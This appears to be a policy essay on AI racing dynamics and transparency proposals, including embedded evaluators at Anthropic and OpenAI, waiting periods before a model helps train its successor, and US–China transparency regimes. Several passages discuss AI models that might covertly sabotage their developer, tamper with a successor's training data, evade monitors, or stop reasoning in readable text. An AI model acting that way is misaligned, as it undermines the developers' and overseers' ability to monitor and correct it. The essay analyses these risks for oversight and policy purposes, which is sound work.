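In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The matches showed people what AI could do while teaching them almost nothing about how to build it. But the plan took many months to write, and US government reports on AI from 2016 probably influenced it too.

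OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a more obvious effect. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. It announced its own chatbot in February 2023, and the Chinese company Baidu presented one in March. Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so investors may have moved much of this money from other kinds of AI.

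Better knowledge of capabilities explains only part of this response. Google had already built a comparable chatbot and knew what such systems could do. It then learned that huge numbers of people wanted to use one. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020 without causing anything like the same rush. A popular product probably spurs investment much more than test results do, and ending the publication of test results would do little to prevent the next rush while companies keep selling their models.

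The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to revealing progress without releasing a product. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon afterwards to have trained it in response, though the announcement may have affected the timing of the release. Nobody has measured how much such announcements change rivals' later training plans, and doing so would be more useful than building another theoretical model of a race.

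Seeing rivals make progress can also weaken safety by making governments less willing to regulate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A government that sees another country catching up may reject safety rules even if its own companies would have accepted them. Accurate information would not remove this pressure when the rival really is close.

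### The reply that shared research removes the reward

The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view of transparency in *AI 2040*, its plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. The plan recommends publishing nearly all advanced AI research as it happens, including algorithms, code and experiment records, while keeping model weights secret. It gives two reasons why this would weaken a race.

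Under full transparency, companies would have less to win by racing. A company that discovers a better algorithm now gains an advantage over its competitors. If everyone received the discovery at once, the company would have much less reason to hurry or take risks for it. The plan's example is AI that no longer reasons in readable text. Many researchers think losing that text would make AI harder to monitor, but each company has an incentive to try such AI in case a rival does so first. With full transparency, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival and could copy the result, so it would have little reason to sacrifice safety by starting first.

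The other reason is that rivals could check whether everyone was keeping to an agreement. Someone planning a forbidden training run might outwit a few overworked inspectors, but would have a much harder time predicting what thousands of outsiders would find in public records.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the argument about rewards with a model of three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power spent on research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If every company published its findings immediately, they would choose the slower pace voluntarily. Each company's research would advance everyone's AI, so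 none could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger its research added.

The numbers are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent evidence for its plan. He also accepts that real publication falls short of this ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research private.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expected shared science and code to tighten the race. The difference may come from how completely and quickly developers share. If a company publishes last year's methods, its competitors catch up, but any company can still get ahead with a new secret discovery, so the race becomes closer while the reward for leading stays the same. Sharing everything immediately removes that reward, at least for algorithms, though companies could still compete for chips and data. A secret project could also use everyone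 else's work while hiding its own.

Openness about capabilities would do much less to remove the reward for being first. If a company publishes only its model's test scores, rivals learn that it is ahead but not how it got there, so the reward is as large as before. Rivals might also learn from the scores how much they have to risk to catch up. *AI 2040* concedes that more moderate transparency would weaken the incentive to race much less. Its proposal relies on the kinds of openness that Bostrom considered most likely to worsen competition.

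Information about safety can also leave the race unchanged. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains just as much by going faster. The audits could still make each model safer.

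Checking that a rival is holding back requires less disclosure than removing its reward for winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms need to see only each other's current capabilities, provided they see them soon enough. Governments could also monitor how companies use their computing power without publishing any algorithms. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a middle option in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, this works only for some sizes of lead, so both sides would first need a fairly good idea of how far ahead the leader is.

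All of these arrangements depend on how the rivals use the information. Two companies that have agreed to slow down can use prompt reports on each other's models to check that both are keeping the agreement, while companies without an agreement mainly learn from the same reports how close the race is.

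## Proposals for who should see what

A report on a company's best internal model could go to a government, a few outside experts or the public. Sharing it more widely would let more people use it to prepare, but could help more rivals race. Some proposals would also control when the company may use the model for its own research.

### Telling only the government

A developer could tell officials about its best models and its plans without publishing anything. Officials could hear of a worrying result within days, and rivals would learn little if the officials kept the information confidential. Officials can also act in ways the public cannot, such as halting a training run or ordering hospitals to patch their software.

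California's confidential summaries are a weak version of this, since by default companies send them only every three months. Amodei's outline for a national law would go much further. It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports giving the government that power, though he expects disputes over judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

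Secrecy is sensible for some information, such as the details of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, which could have helped attackers. But a forecast that AI will soon do most accounting would not help attackers, and keeping it secret would stop accountants, universities and employers from preparing. Telling only the government therefore gives up most of the diffuse benefit that Bostrom expected from foresight.

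Bostrom also pointed out that foresight makes it easier for a state to take over the leading AI projects. A government that sees a breakthrough coming has time to nationalise a company, or to gain control of it through contracts and security orders, before the company is powerful enough to resist. A takeover could leave fewer teams racing by merging competing projects, and a state could test a model for longer than a company that needs revenue. But a takeover could also give one leader control of the most powerful AI, and other states might respond by speeding up their own projects.

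Secrecy would make a harmful takeover harder to stop, because legislators, judges and voters might not know what the state was gaining. It might also fail to keep the information from foreign rivals. During the Manhattan Project, most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, while spies inside the project passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

People also disagree about whether a wider audience would lead to better decisions. Bostrom contrasts technocrats, who would leave the decisions to a small, well-informed group, with advocates of public debate. A technocrat might fear that frightened voters would demand badly designed rules. Someone who favours public debate might reply that the small group would include company staff, who gain from developing AI quickly, and officials who depend on those staff for advice.

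Each side has some evidence. Secrecy kept outsiders from pressing the British government to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. But Zhang's experiments suggest that telling people about automation barely changes what they want governments to do. Publication may help mainly by reaching the few outsiders, such as opposition politicians and independent scientists, who know how to use the information.

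### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access as an AI developer's employees. She can examine confidential evidence and publish her conclusions, so the public learns something about unreleased models without seeing the company's secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

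Evaluators inside a company can also start earlier than outsiders, who have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

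How much the public gains from a review depends on the terms of the reviewer's agreement with the company. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. In its own approach, set out on 14 October, METR asks for the right to disclose redactions and to say whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

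METR used its new right in its heavily redacted November assessment, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

OpenAI's terms are narrower, giving each assessor access to what its particular task requires. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the pledge.

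Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

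Apollo's restriction on conversations could matter a great deal. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew partly on staff interviews, and under Apollo's terms METR would have needed the company to confirm much of what the staff said. But the restriction protects readers from office rumours, and a company that often refused to confirm staff statements would look as if it had something to hide.

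METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and decide for itself what to look for in it. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors, a kind of assessment METR proposed in October. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

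Redaction seems to remove more evidence about AI progress than about AI behaviour. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review of misalignment, but it removed much of the November assessment of its research speed, which contained evidence that could help competitors. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, and the October reviewers had seen much less information. If the pattern holds, embedded evaluators will improve public forecasts of losing control more than public forecasts of capability.

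Delay is another weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter. A finding made just after one report could still go unreported for almost three months. GovAI therefore also recommends clear ways for evaluators to escalate urgent problems, which could mean going straight to the company's board or a regulator.

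Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, although METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight. A law could fix the last problem by requiring a company to respond to a serious finding within a set time.

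### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei wants the law to make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones to help improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

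The wait would give people time to test the model before its mistakes could affect the next one. If companies could use the model for safety research in the meantime, safety researchers would also have better tools than their colleagues for two or three months. But outsiders would learn something from the wait only if embedded evaluators or government testers examined the model during it and told people what they found.

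Lifland modelled a wait of this length starting in January 2027. The median delay was about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work. The total delay is not simply the sum of the waits for successive models, probably because researchers keep working with the previous model. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to significantly better models, so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading its research models in many small steps.

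Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would add only 12 weeks.

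Patel supports Amodei's wait but would require a company to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel argues that this would alert the public and governments, stop the leading company from gathering too much power in secret, and help developers learn how to align their models.

If Amodei's rule had applied to Mythos, a wait starting in late February, when most staff had an early version, would have ended in late April or May. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos to improve later models until 7 September, 90 days after Fable 5 came out. But it would probably have released Fable 5 sooner if its own research had depended on the release.

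Patel would still give companies time to make a model honest and build safeguards against misuse. He would also consider letting the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work. But then outsiders could not see how well the model does AI research, which is the ability they most need to know about to forecast the pace of AI progress.

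### Whether a model unsafe to release is safe to use internally

Many staff at the leading companies now think their best models are too dangerous to release, which makes Patel's condition look reckless. He replies that a company that can't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next generation of AI. He compares such a company to someone who won't take a dangerous dog to the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

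This reply is strong if the company fears the model itself. A model that might sabotage its developer could do far more damage with access to training code and thousands of other agents than in a conversation with a customer. For example, it might tamper with its successor's training data and make every later model harder to trust.

It is much weaker if the company fears the model's users. Suppose one person in a million wants help with a biological weapon, and safeguards stop 99% of those who try. Among 100 million customers, about 100 would try and about one would succeed. Among 2,000 employees, the chance that anyone would succeed is about one in 50,000. The company can also vet and supervise its employees. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be too dangerous to release but fairly safe to use for research.

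Patel anticipates part of this objection, arguing that monitors that cannot catch a model helping somebody make a weapon cannot catch a group of rogue agents either. But the tasks differ, because a customer can hide her purpose and divide her request into innocent-looking questions, while the company can read its agents' reasoning and see everything they do on its computers. METR's exercise at Anthropic suggested that reading the reasoning helps monitors a great deal, so the difference will shrink if models stop writing their reasoning in a form that people can follow.

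Patel's claim is therefore too broad. A company that holds back a model because it can't tell what the model is trying to do should not use it to build a successor. But Anthropic paused releases in November because its misuse filters were weak. The quality of those filters alone does not show whether a model is safe to use for internal research, because it is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage its developer.

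Patel's condition could be worthwhile even though the claim behind it is too broad. It would give a company a strong reason to build better safeguards, because its own research would have to wait for them. It would also tempt the company to release a model before the safeguards were ready, so someone independent would have to approve the safeguards. One compromise would be to count monitored access for 10,000 vetted researchers as a release. They could study the model for 90 days, and there would be 10,000 times fewer users to monitor than with 100 million customers.

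### How much an international agreement could open up

*AI 2040* recommends publishing nearly all AI research. This is the most open of several plans that the AI Futures Project considers for an agreement between the United States and China. Under each plan that permits new training, both governments could check how companies use their computers, the public could still use advanced AI, and model weights would stay secret. The plans differ in how much other information could leave the research site.

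| Regime | What leaves the site, besides weights for serving customers | Advances that leak | Advances a secret project must find itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nearly all code, experiments and research records | 67% | 33% |
| Filtered | Redacted reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% | 53% |
| Closed | Nothing | 14% | 86% |

"Advances" here means progress in algorithms. The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress comes from better training data, some of which would stay secret. In the filtered regime, most leaks would come from researchers who remember ideas when they leave the site. The closed regime would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site, unable to communicate with anyone outside.

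If the estimates are right, each move towards openness cuts the work left for a secret project by about 38%. Moving from the closed to the filtered regime lets outsiders see only what isn't redacted, while total transparency lets anyone examine the evidence. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It also expects agreed limits on progress to leave fewer new algorithms to steal.

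Under total transparency, anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models with the same access as a company researcher. To protect the weights and the secret part of the training data, outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing 10 terabytes of weights would take nearly four months, even if the thief had the whole connection, and everything sent would be copied to a public database.

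Many more scientists could then study how to control AI, and governments would no longer depend on company employees to explain the latest evidence. It would also be much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to a company or a politician. But a company might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models deceive people, because it could not hide the results.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains how such transparency would have helped with METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Cotra had just spent months working on. METR had to justify each question by showing an obvious connection to misalignment, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information, and when a wider group finally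 discussed it, they noticed many things the first few had missed.

Cotra also says total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because some of the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop. Her preference for openness is persuasive because she has seen firsthand how restrictions hide important evidence. But her experience does not show how much a secret project would gain from openness, which is the main uncertainty in choosing between the regimes.

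*AI 2040* also considers banning large-scale AI research. Governments would then need to inspect data centres but not algorithms, since there would be no new ones to disclose.

### Comparing the proposals

Several of these proposals could work together. For example, an embedded evaluator could check that a company's researchers were observing a waiting period and warn the government at once if they were not. The table shows which step in Bostrom's argument each proposal would help most, from learning what AI can do to acting before the danger arrives.

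| Proposal | Who learns what | How soon | Step it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-only disclosure | Officials learn about internal models and plans | Days to months | Acting on a forecast | Others can't prepare, or check what the state does |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see private evidence, and the public sees their conclusions | At once for evaluators, perhaps quarterly for the public | Forecasting loss of control | Companies can redact evidence and ignore findings |
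| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody, unless testers examine the model and report | 60 to 90 days before research use | Acting in time | Small upgrades could avoid it |
| Patel's release rule | Everyone can use the model | At least 90 days before research use | Learning what AI can do | It could expose the public to misuse |
| Total transparency | Everyone sees nearly all research | Almost immediately | Forecasting capability and loss of control | Companies and states must give up valuable secrets |
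| Filtered transparency | Auditors see the research, and others see redacted reports | At once for auditors, later for others | Acting on a forecast, through an agreement to slow down | Many advances leak, but the public still can't see all the evidence |
| Closed research | Only auditors on site see the research | At once for auditors | Acting on a forecast, through an agreement to slow down | Nobody outside can check the auditors' judgement |
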